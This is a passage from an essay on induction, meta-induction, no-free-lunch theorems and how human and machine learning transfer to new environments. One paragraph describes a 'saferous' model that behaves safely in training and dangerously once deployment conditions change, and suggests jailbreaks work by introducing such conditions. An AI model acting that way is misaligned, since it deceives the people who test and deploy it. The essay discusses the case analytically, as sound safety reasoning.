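With ten methods, the meta-inductivist can be at most 0.85 points per round behind the best one after ten rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.0085 after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless after only ten rounds. It also requires forecasts that can take intermediate values, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain. If a lone meta-inductivist had to say either "rain" or "dry", an adversary could make every forecast wrong. Schurz's solution is a group of meta-inductivists who split their forecasts in the right proportions, so that the group's average score comes close to the best method's.

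So far this justifies only meta-induction. Schurz then observes that scientific and everyday induction have done better than their actual rivals, such as astrology and divination, so a meta-inductivist should favour ordinary induction. He argues that this step is not circular, because the mathematics has already justified relying on track records.

Sterkenburg objects that the step supports ordinary induction only for now. If astrologers began to do better tomorrow, a meta-inductivist would start moving towards astrology, so the argument does not justify a lasting commitment to induction.

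A version of Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds also applies to forecasters. A forecaster who plans to use induction until tomorrow and then switch to counter-induction has the same record so far as one who will always use induction. Schurz answers that nobody uses such methods, and that a meta-inductivist does not need a separate record for each of them. A variant of meta-induction that tracks only the basic methods also does as well in the long run as any forecaster who switches between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

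Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. If all histories count equally, a meta-inductivist scores one half on average, like everyone else. The guarantee is possible because two methods with the same average can have very different patterns of wins and losses. Laplace's rule, for example, does slightly worse in most histories than a rule that treats every coin as fair, but far better in a few. Wolpert argues that such a pattern is no reason to prefer either method under the usual theory of rational choice, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. He adds that the guarantee applies poorly to real science, where researchers compare only a few theories and do not change their minds after every observation.

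Wolpert also gives an example in which cross-validation does worse than a coin toss, while anti-cross-validation, which picks the worst method, does better. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If she could see the predictions of anti-cross-validation, she would come to match its success wherever it was the best method available. He also objects to the even average because it gives zero probability to all the infinite histories in which meta-induction beats other methods in the long run. He argues that these are the only histories in which an intelligent method has a chance of succeeding.

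Schurz seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange on Hume's problem. The usual theory of rational choice requires probabilities for the possible histories, and Hume asked where we could get them. Someone without such probabilities has a good reason to choose a method that cannot fall far behind the others she knows about. But Wolpert is right that this gives her no reason to expect good predictions. If none of the available forecasters can predict the weather, she will not be able to predict it either.

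### Bismuth, wax and local assumptions

The philosophers Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton question whether all inductive inferences rest on a single premise that Hume could challenge. Sober accepts that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but denies that they all need the same one. Inferring that they do would be like concluding that one woman is everybody's mother because everybody has a mother. Okasha argues that Hume's reasoning is a problem only for people who follow a fixed rule for projecting the past into the future, and doubts that people follow one.

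Norton compares two inferences from chemistry. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but we cannot conclude that all wax melts at 91 degrees because a few samples do. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must come from facts about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. The principle that nature is uniform is too vague to determine which inference to trust, but a chemist can decide from what is known about elements and mixtures.

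On this view, we justify each local assumption with others. A forecaster in San Diego trusts persistence because she knows how summer weather behaves on that coast. She knows this from instruments, which she trusts because she knows how they work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same idea to machine learning when they let users defend their models with knowledge of the problem. They reject the demand for a general principle that the world is regular enough for induction to work, a demand they find both in Hume and in discussions of the no-free-lunch theorems.

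The obvious worry is a regress. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by testing samples, but in doing so they relied on earlier assumptions, which also needed support. If we keep going back, we reach a learner who had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Norton compares our assumptions to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up though none could stay up alone. The comparison fairly describes how scientists argue, but it does not explain why we should prefer our assumptions to a counter-inductivist's, which could support one another in the same way.

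Even if every inference depends on particular circumstances, as the local view holds, an agent that is good at acquiring local knowledge could still do well in a wide range of environments, which is all that Yudkowsky means by generality. The same chemist can find out about bismuth, wax and steel, and can use each result where it applies. The local view therefore need not favour Chollet, though it might seem to.

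### Predicting from what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues try to explain where the first assumptions come from. They begin with Schurz's idea that we should compare a method only with rivals we could use. Instead of listing the available forecasters, they measure how accessible any piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. To get the text of *Hamlet*, one person may need the whole play written out, while another with an internet connection needs only a short command. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*". Accessibility therefore depends on everything a person already has, which they call the person's information vantage point.

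Their ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, except that the programs it considers can read all the information in the vantage point. A program therefore counts as short if it can look up most of what it needs. This also makes it easier to choose a language in which to measure simplicity, because the learner has access to every language in the vantage point.

The main theorem compares this learner with any rival:

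L(M_q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + c

Here x is the sequence of observations, q is the information in the vantage point, M_q is the ideal learner with access to q, and p is the rival's program, including any data stored in it. L is the total log loss, the score we used for the coin-flipping rules. I_q(p : x) is the number of bits the ideal learner would save on x if it could also read p. The constant c depends only on the reference machine. In words, a rival can do substantially better than the ideal learner only if its program contains information about the observations that the vantage point lacks.

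For instance, suppose x is a record of 1,000 fair coin flips. A program that already contains the record loses nothing, while the ideal learner loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the program contains about 1,000 bits of information about the flips. An endless list of random digits unrelated to the flips would give a program no advantage.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that someone who lacks the right information can design a program that contains it only by luck. If a short design program produces the rival, using the vantage point and any number of random digits, then the information the rival contains about the observations is on average at most the length of the design program plus a constant. Their proof implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million.

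In Laplace's sunrise example, a program could predict that the sun will rise 1,826,213 times and then stop. The program would have to contain that number, which takes 21 binary digits, or a way to compute it. If the sun did stop then, a learner who expected another sunrise would do worse than the program that day. But the learner would have had no better policy available, because nobody could have picked this program out beforehand from all the similar ones with different dates.

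The 19-number example is similar. Once we see that 4 stays 4, we can easily write a predictor that chooses the rule "leave every number unchanged". The more complicated rule also leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged but turns 0 into 9. To single out that rule before seeing all three numbers, we would have had to build equivalent information into the predictor.

### What the ideal learner leaves out

This learner is uncomputable, like ordinary Solomonoff induction, so nobody can run it. The theorem also ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They describe an approximation that can compete with any rival whose program is short and fast, but its extra running time grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program. A real learner may therefore do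 much worse than a rival that contains no extra information but is better designed for the time available.

The theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets a learner limit its losses by giving cautious probabilities. If the learner must predict 0 or 1 each time and is scored only by its number of mistakes, Putnam's example applies, and there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, though neither contains any special information. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

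A follower of Hume could also object that the practical conclusion, that no realistic rival can do much better, still depends on induction. The theorems are pure mathematics and assume nothing about the world. But to reach that conclusion, Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that a computer could in principle carry out every physical process, including an engineer's thinking. If this is true, we know it from experience.

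They also prove a limit on the ideal learner's expected loss that holds against every rival, provided that a computable process generates the observations. The limit depends on how complex that process is from the learner's vantage point, and they consider it the weaker result because nothing we know now can guarantee that the process is simple. As they put it, "we cannot be sure that the world adheres to any structure". Like Schurz, they give a reason to use a method without showing that it will succeed.

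### What the missing proof changes

Chollet and Yudkowsky both treat the world as regular. Yudkowsky says outright that it is. Chollet relied on regularity when he used past cases of feral children to draw conclusions about minds in general, and in his 2019 paper he set aside the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that all problems are equally likely. They disagree about how much of the world's order a single agent can learn, and how quickly.

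Hume's problem applies equally to people, octopuses and computers, so it gives none of them an advantage. If the lack of a proof that regularities will continue stopped a machine from predicting well, it would stop a human too. How well an agent predicts depends on whether the regularities it relies on continue, not on whether anyone can prove that they will. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human, although the engineers who built it had no solution to Hume's problem.

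Without a proof we lack certainty, which matters most when a single failure would do serious harm. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety modelled on Goodman's grue. They consider any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training but stops holding once people start using it, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards. A developer who trains the system only on safe responses has also trained it only on saferous ones, and cannot tell from the training record alone which of the two it has learned. They suggest that most techniques for getting language models to ignore their safety training work by introducing a condition of this kind. To rule out saferous behaviour, a developer therefore needs evidence beyond good behaviour in training, such as tests under conditions that the training did not include, though these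 tests cannot cover every condition the system might meet.

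## How organisms manage in environments they did not evolve in

Living things often end up in conditions their ancestors never met. Rats live in subway tunnels, and people spend months in submarines. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that human brains outperform those of other primates in a very wide range of environments, and that natural selection had not specifically prepared them for many of these. His explanation was that these environments have enough in common with familiar ones at a deep level. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

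1. Natural selection and learning fit organisms to regularities in their surroundings.
2. Some of these regularities hold only in the habitat where the organisms evolved, while others hold almost everywhere.
3. An ability keeps working wherever the regularities it relies on still hold.
4. Therefore, an ability that relies on widespread regularities will carry over to environments that the organism's ancestors never met.

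The argument predicts transfer, meaning good performance in a new kind of environment, when the old and new environments share the relevant regularity, and failure when they do not. To test this, we have to name the regularity before we see how the animal copes when it changes. If we chose the regularity afterwards, we could make the prediction fit any result.

Sea turtle hatchlings dig out of the sand at night and crawl towards the brightest low part of the horizon. On a natural beach this takes them away from the dark dunes and to the sea, which reflects light from the sky. Someone who knew only this rule could predict that floodlights behind a beach would draw hatchlings inland, and they do. Many then die of exhaustion or are hit by cars. The rule still works on unlit beaches, including those where no turtle has nested before.

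### When it pays to learn

A hatchling would gain little from learning from a wrong turn, because it makes this journey only once. In 1991 David Stephens examined when natural selection favours learning over fixed behaviour, distinguishing how predictable events are within an animal's lifetime from how predictable they are between generations. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within each one.

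Suppose a bird eats 100 berries in its life. Each time it chooses between a red one and a blue one, and only one of the two is nourishing. One bird always eats red. Another starts with a random colour, stays with it as long as the berries are nourishing, and switches after a bad one. We can charge the second bird five meals for the cost of growing and running a brain that learns. On average, the two birds get these numbers of nourishing meals:

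| Which colour is nourishing | Always eats red | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Red, in every generation | 100 | 94.5 |
| The same colour for a bird's whole life, but red or blue with equal chance in each generation | 50 | 94.5 |
| Red or blue with equal chance at each meal | 50 | 45 |

If red food is always nourishing, a bird born preferring red already has what a learning bird must find out. If the nourishing colour changes at random from meal to meal, the learning bird has nothing to find out and has spent resources on a brain it cannot use. This is a small version of the universe in which Yudkowsky conceded that humans would do badly. The ability to learn does have biological drawbacks, as fruit flies bred to learn better tend to compete less well as larvae and live shorter lives.

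Learning can also be beneficial when nothing changes between generations. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled an animal with a limited number of memory slots. Each slot can hold either an inborn response to one kind of situation or a response that the animal learns and may later forget. They assumed that inborn responses are always right, which put learning at a disadvantage in the comparison.

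Suppose an animal has room for ten responses, each either inborn or learned. An inborn response is always right, a learned one is right 90 per cent of the time, and a guess is right half the time. If the animal meets only 12 kinds of situation, ten inborn responses make it right about 92 per cent of the time, while ten learned responses could not get it above 90. If it meets 1,000 kinds, ten inborn responses cover only 1 per cent of them, and the animal is right about half the time. But if the same few of these situations keep coming up for a while before others replace them, an animal that learned its responses might have one ready on 80 per cent of occasions, and would be right 82 per cent of the time.

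Dridi and Lehmann's model also has a consequence for new environments, which it was not designed to study. The animal's ancestors met all 1,000 situations, but its learned responses do not depend on that, so it would deal with a new kind of situation just as it deals with the others. Selection for coping with variety can therefore produce an ability that extends beyond that variety, provided that new situations also recur for long enough to learn.

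### What forty generations did to fruit flies

Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested some of these ideas by experimental evolution, in which researchers set up an environment and see what evolves in it, rather than picking out animals with a trait they want. *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) describes their first experiment, in which they varied how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the best action and how consistently the same action was best.

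In theory, if learning has no drawbacks of its own, a fly should follow its experience when doing so leads to the best action more often than always choosing the usual best action would. If the same action is best 90 per cent of the time and experience indicates the right action only 70 per cent of the time, the fly does better to ignore its experience. The experiment ran for 30 generations. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the thesis from this work, reports that the combination of the two factors determined whether the flies evolved learning or an unlearned preference.

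The second experiment was about why animals learn some things more easily than others. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia found that rats readily connect illness with a taste but do not connect it with a light. Dunlap and Stephens gave flies quinine, a bitter substance, paired with particular colours or smells, and varied how reliable each signal was. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever type of signal, colour or smell, had been reliable in their environment. A University of Minnesota press release, *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), says this confirmed that reliability over many generations determines what animals can learn.

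"Determines" is a little strong for an experiment of this size. Ordinary fruit flies can already learn about both colours and smells, so selection changed the balance between two existing abilities rather than creating a new one. There is also little direct evidence beyond these flies. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) call the literature that directly tests such theories "still small" and note that definitions of change differ between models.

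Even so, the flies support part of Chollet's case. They had inherited expectations about which signals to trust, shaped by their ancestors' surroundings, rather than a neutral ability to learn whatever their own surroundings might teach. Other species have different expectations. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn biases, points out that foraging birds often prefer to look somewhere else after they have found food. This suits a bird that has just emptied a flower of nectar, but it is the opposite of what worked for our berry-eating bird.

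A bias that evolved in one habitat can still suit many others. Spoiled food makes rats ill in cities and fields alike, and in both places its taste is a better warning than the lighting. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats Garcia's rats as an example of how natural selection can adjust a shared way of learning to different ways of life. On that account, an animal can have a general method of forming associations, while natural selection adjusts which ones it forms and how fast.

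Success in a new habitat may also owe nothing to learning. The fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* is native to Europe and has settled in Chile. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* describes a test in which female flies had to learn whether quinine was paired with the smell of banana or strawberry, then choose where to lay their eggs. The introduced flies learned about as well as the native flies, but did better overall because they laid more eggs. A count of only the eggs laid in good places could therefore have made them seem better at learning.

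### Forgetting and the news

Human memory may be a case where the relevant regularity extends very far. Keeping every memory equally ready would take a lot of resources, so a limited memory does best by keeping ready what the person is most likely to need. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) investigated whether human memory does this.

They began with Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the 1880s with lists of nonsense syllables. He measured how much effort a person saves when relearning a list after a delay. Anderson and Schooler fitted his results with the formula

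P = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

where T is the delay in hours and P is the percentage of effort saved. The formula gives savings of about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. If people went on losing the same fraction every day as on the first, they would have practically nothing left after a month. Instead, forgetting starts fast and then slows down.

Anderson and Schooler looked at how often people need the same information again, using two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of speech to young children, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. They assumed that readers had to recall what each word in a headline referred to, and that Anderson had to recall something about the sender of each message.

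A word that had been in the headlines on half of the past 100 days had about a 50 per cent chance of appearing the next day. The time since its last appearance also mattered. On the fitted line, a word from yesterday's headlines has about a 12 per cent chance of appearing today, compared with 2.6 per cent for a word that last appeared ten days ago and 0.5 per cent after 100 days. This decline also starts fast and then slows down, and the speech and the e-mail showed the same type of decline. A companion paper on the speech, *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?* (Schooler and Anderson, 1991), used more than 18,500 utterances. A curve like the one for Ebbinghaus's data accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how soon words came up again, compared with 88 per cent for a curve that always falls by the same fraction.

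They also found a subtler match. People who study something twice in quick succession remember it well on a test soon afterwards, but a long gap between the two sessions works better for a much later test. The headlines follow the same pattern. Among words that appeared exactly twice in 100 days, those with two appearances close together were more likely to return soon but less likely to return after a long absence. A name that is in the news twice in one week and then disappears for a month probably belonged to a passing story.

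The curves match in shape, but Ebbinghaus's savings fall with an exponent of 0.126, while the odds that a headline word returns fall with an exponent of 0.73. Anderson and Schooler had argued in advance that the exponents could differ, because effort saved and the odds of needing a word are different measures. This is reasonable, but it allows more results to count as consistent with the theory. The shapes are also only approximate. In *The Precise Time Course of Retention*, Rubin, Hinton and Wenzel (1999) collected much more precise data on forgetting over short delays, with 100 people in each of five conditions, and none of the 105 simple formulas they tried fitted adequately.

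Anderson and Schooler believed that memory takes its form from the environment, but they allowed that the resemblance between the two could be a coincidence. Memory could also have shaped the environment, since people wrote the headlines and e-mails. The flies are better evidence of cause and effect because Dunlap and Stephens changed the environment and then saw the flies change.

If the explanation is right, however, human memory is a good example of transfer. Early humans had no newspapers or e-mail. Their memory may have evolved to suit how food, dangers and neighbours recurred in small groups, or each person's memory may adjust during life. Either way, memory is useful for e-mail because things that have come up often and recently tend to come up again there, as they did in small groups.

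### A human brain in an octopus's body

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued against general intelligence by imagining a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He predicted that it would probably fail to control the body and soon die. He argued that a human brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these to gain control of a body.

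Yudkowsky answered that there are two ways for a brain to be unsuited to a body. The part that controls movement, the motor cortex, might be like a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance and cannot learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from the record, but with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It would then also begin at 73 per cent, but it could change. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 7 per cent of the time. These are the chances of heads that each rule gives as the flips come in:

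| Flips seen | Fixed at 73% | Laplace's rule with the head start | Laplace's rule from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 40% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 13% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 8% | 7% |

Yudkowsky thought the biased rule could learn the new frequency in about another thousand flips. By then its estimate has moved most of the way to the new frequency, but it is still much further off than the estimate of a rule without the head start was after a hundred flips. A strong expectation that turns out to be wrong therefore slows learning even in a brain that can overcome it.

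Chollet could be right that the creature on the sea floor would die within days, even if Yudkowsky is right that its brain would eventually have mastered the body. Since the fixed rule and the biased rule start with the same prediction, we could not tell from the creature's early failures which kind of brain it had. Someone would have to keep it alive and see whether it improved.

The case also leaves open whether the octopus's arms keep their neurons. Roughly two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and they control much of what the arms do. They would give the human brain a great deal of help if they stayed in place, but without them the arms might be useless to any brain, including an octopus's.

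Yudkowsky doubted that the answer mattered much for AI. As with sight in the dark, he expected that evolution would have prepared our ancestors for random bodies if they had sometimes had them. He imagined a program that practises on randomly generated bodies for three days and can then quickly learn any body of that kind. Robotics researchers have since pursued this idea. He also expected that people at a console would learn to control an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or would write software that learned to do it for them.

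### An extra thumb

Several hundred people have tried the Third Thumb, a robotic body part that no human ancestor had. Designed by Dani Clode, it straps to the side of the right hand opposite the real thumb. Pressing with the right big toe pulls it across the hand, and pressing with the left big toe pulls it up towards the fingers. The harder the wearer presses, the further it moves.

Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested a device that adds an extra thumb to the hand on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Visitors had up to a minute to get used to the device while the researchers explained what to do, then 60 seconds for one of two tasks. Some used only the extra thumb to pick pegs out of a board and drop them in a basket. Others used the extra thumb together with the rest of the hand to move foam objects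 of different shapes.

Four visitors could not use the extra thumb because it did not fit or their feet could not control it, and another 13 could not do the task. That left 333 people who moved pegs and 246 who moved foam objects, all within their first minute of using the thumb. Age made a clear difference, but handedness and hobbies that need skilled hands did not. The University of Cambridge's *Getting to grips with an extra thumb* reports that six of the 13 who failed were under ten, and that even 12- to 16-year-olds struggled more than young adults.

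The trial is evidence that the adult motor system is not limited to the standard set of limbs, though it tested only one added part. It is closer to Yudkowsky's console than to Chollet's operation, because the researchers explained how the thumb worked and the visitors used their whole intelligence, not just their motor cortex, to control it.

The visitors had also all pressed things with their feet and picked things up with their hands before, so only the connection between the two was new. Clode's thumb moves in proportion to pressure and goes back when the pressure stops, like the accelerator of a car. Engineers choose regularities like this when they want people to learn to use a device quickly, so the visitors' success is partly due to good design. A more informative trial would vary the relation between toes and thumb. If the thumb moved less the harder people pressed, or if its direction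 depended on the previous press, we could see how learning slows as the relation becomes less familiar.

The trial cannot show what would happen to a brain that grew up in an alien body, because every visitor's brain had developed in a human body and still had one. The children's results could mean that people need years of practice with an ordinary body before they can easily add to it, which would suggest that a newborn brain would struggle in an octopus's body. But children may also do worse because they are less patient with instructions or because they are lighter, since the pressure sensors did not suit very light children.

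A young brain might just as easily do better than an adult's, because it has not yet adapted to a particular body. The muscle twitches during sleep that Thompson and Cosmelli mentioned might also help fit its nerve connections to an unusual body, within limits. Nobody has measured those limits, and an adult's success with a toy thumb is not evidence of what they are.

### What the Moon landings show about brains

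Yudkowsky considered the Moon the clearest case of human generality. He argued that people can walk there and octopuses cannot because humans solve a much more general problem. Twelve people have walked on the Moon, but they relied on several abilities that carried over for different reasons.

Astronauts could still walk on the Moon, with some adjustment. A walker's body swings over each planted foot like an upside-down pendulum, and gravity has to keep it from flying off. The highest speed at which this works is proportional to the square root of gravity, so on the Moon it is about 40 per cent of what it is on Earth. Astronauts who wanted to go faster had to lope or hop. They had practised on Earth in rigs that supported most of their weight, and they soon got around well, although some fell over. The same relation between gravity, leg length and maximum walking speed held on the Moon, with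 a lower value for gravity.

The human ability to breathe did not carry over to the Moon. Human lungs need air, and the astronauts survived because engineers had reproduced part of Earth's environment inside their suits. An octopus could also survive on the Moon for a while if the same engineers built it a water-filled suit. The astronauts' survival is therefore mainly evidence about the people who planned the trip. They had to predict conditions that nobody had experienced, and they could do so because the laws they had tested on Earth also hold on the Moon. This is a strong case of transfer, since a mistake about those laws would have killed the crew.

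Chollet could reply that a civilisation achieved the Apollo programme, not a brain. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours and could not have done it. He is right that a human brain does not get anyone to the Moon without a long history of shared learning. But the difference between humans and octopuses still needs explaining. No octopus has taken part in that history, and brains are probably part of the reason, even if bodies, lifespans and social habits also matter. The Moon landings are good evidence that humans with a scientific culture are more general than any other animals we know of, but they do not show how much of this generality any one person would have alone.

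### Special rules for special environments

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues explain human success differently. *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999) describes the mind as a collection of simple rules, each of which works because it fits the structure of certain environments, a fit they call ecological rationality. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes the study of ecological rationality as finding out in which environments a strategy succeeds or fails, and why. On this view, people cope in many places because they have many rules, and there may be no single ability behind them. Simon's ant, which gets home across a complicated beach by following a few simple rules, is a precursor of this idea.

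Their best-known rule is "take the best". Suppose we want to guess which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. We start with the clue that has been right most often in the past, which might be whether attendance is above average. If the schools differ on this clue, we use it to decide and ignore everything else. Otherwise, we try the next best clue, and continue until we find one on which the schools differ.

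Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared this rule, take the best, with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for each clue and adds up the weighted clues. Collins's *Model complexity* reports that the comparison covered 20 data sets, on subjects including school dropout and the fertility of fish. When the methods were tested on cases not used to fit them, take the best was right 71 per cent of the time, a rule that weighted all clues equally 69 per cent, and regression 68 per cent.

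Ignoring information can help because a method with many weights to estimate may fit them to chance patterns in a small sample. Collins explains that equal weights are biased but less affected by random variation in the data. Whether ignoring clues causes errors also depends on their correct weights. Suppose the correct weights for three yes-or-no clues are 4, 2 and 1. The first clue outweighs the other two combined, so take the best always gives the same answer as the full calculation. If the correct weights are 3, 2 and 2, the second and third clues can together outweigh the first, and take the best will sometimes choose wrongly because it ignores them.

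Gigerenzer and Todd are right that a rule's success depends on the match between rule and environment, as the no-free-lunch theorems lead us to expect and the turtles sadly illustrate. But the contest over 20 data sets is some evidence against the view that each environment needs its own rule, because the same rule, take the best, did well on data from both schools and fish ponds. These problems must have shared some structure that suited it. Many practical problems probably have one or two clues that matter much more than the rest, and few past examples to learn from. Take the best also learns the order of the clues from data, so it brings a way of learning to each problem.

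The contest is limited evidence in either direction. A lead of three percentage points over regression is small, and researchers picked the data sets. With far more examples, regression's estimates would be less noisy, so its disadvantage would shrink. Unlike ordinary regression, modern statistical methods also include safeguards against fitting chance patterns in the data.

A mind with many rules needs a way to choose among them. If each rule has a fixed trigger, people should behave like turtles when the trigger turns up in the wrong place. If people can work out which rule suits an unfamiliar situation, they have a general ability as well as special rules. People seem to respond to fixed triggers in some cases and work out which rule to use in others.

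### Local rules inside a general learner

Cancer patients are often disgusted by a food they ate shortly before chemotherapy, even though they know the drug caused their nausea. Humans share the bias that Garcia found in rats, a tendency to blame nausea on food. For nearly all of our history, nausea was likely to come from a bad meal, so the bias misleads us when the cause is a drug.

People can still reason about the bias and work around it. Researchers have given children a strongly flavoured sweet between a meal and the treatment, so that they come to dislike mainly the sweet rather than ordinary food. Similarly, people who know how hatchlings find the sea can turn off or shield the lights behind a beach, while the hatchlings have no way to discover that their rule has stopped working.

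This suggests a rough division of human abilities by the range of environments they suit. Appetites, reflexes and the first stages of controlling a body seem suited mainly to the environment humans evolved in, which fits Chollet's description of a brain specialised in being human. The tendency to remember frequent and recent things best seems to suit a much wider range, as far as the evidence goes. Deliberate learning, in which people try something, notice that it failed and look for the reason, has worked in the widest range of places, from cockpits to the Moon. It requires little more than that causes keep having the same effects.

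Deliberate learning is also slow and involves many mistakes, so it works best when mistakes do the learner little harm. A newborn animal in the sea has to control its body almost at once, while an adult at a console can crash an octopus-like robot a thousand times without being hurt. Human culture provides much of this safety, along with lessons from other people's mistakes. Some of the versatility we credit to human brains therefore comes from having time and protection to learn, and another learner with the same advantages might be as versatile or more so.

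## Measuring intelligence across environments

Human abilities work well in some environments and badly in others, and so do those of machines. To say how intelligent someone or something is overall, we have to combine its results from many environments, usually in a weighted average. Suppose two agents, A and B, get these scores out of ten in a maze, a card game and an auction:

| Agent | Maze | Card game | Auction | Average with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 | Average with weights 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 |
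|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7.85 | 2.65 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.35 | 3.15 |

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on how the environments are weighted. A wins easily if the maze and the card game make up most of the average, and B wins if the auction counts for enough. If the maze and the card game count equally, B leads only when the auction gets more than 80 per cent of the weight. Someone who doesn't know the right weights can then still rank A above B if they are sure that the auction deserves less than that.

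The units of the scores also act as weights. If we scored the auction out of 100 instead, A would get 20 and B would get 30, and B would have the higher plain average across the three scores, 13 to 12.3.

One agent dominates another when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The weights then don't affect which of the two ranks higher. If A raised its auction score from 2 to 4, it would beat B with any weights. The weather forecaster who counted repeats for a hundred days dominated two rivals across three towns, but no longer did once we added a fourth.

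### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate, with weights that do not depend on anyone's culture or species. In *Universal Intelligence* they define an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments.

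Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit prevents an environment from counting for more just because its rewards are scored on a larger scale, as the auction did when we scored it out of 100. The limit also means they don't have to choose how much to value a reward today compared with one next year, because each environment has its own schedule of rewards.

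The measure weights environments by complexity, not difficulty. A complicated environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Its designers chose complexity so that agents would benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty 10-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player will say yes again, but in round thirteen the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. This kind of luck adds little to an average over many environments, because the simpler game without the gun has more weight.

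Legg and Hutter then ranked some imaginary and real agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that carries little weight in the score. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, scores higher than both. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. A program that also remembers its previous action can succeed there. A program that looks two steps ahead can also learn to climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, even though the climb itself brings no reward.

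AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed, gets the top score. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would rank. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs. Their view on this was close to Chollet's.

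The formula can't be calculated exactly because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, a related test that people have taken, replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure. Test takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (answer m, complexity 9) or a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g, complexity 12). Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that test takers only watch and predict, while an agent in the real world also has to act.

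The formula also gives simple environments enormous influence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, worries that an agent could get lucky in a few simple environments and gain a lead that a better agent could never make up in harder ones. He adds that short programs deserve more weight in Solomonoff induction, where programs serve as answers, but that here they serve as questions, and longer programs pose harder ones. The right weighting depends on what the measure is for. A forecast of how an agent will do should give most weight to the environments it will probably meet, while a test that has to separate two very good agents needs hard problems.

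### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that it can change the ranking of agents, but Hibbard proved that its effects can be much worse.

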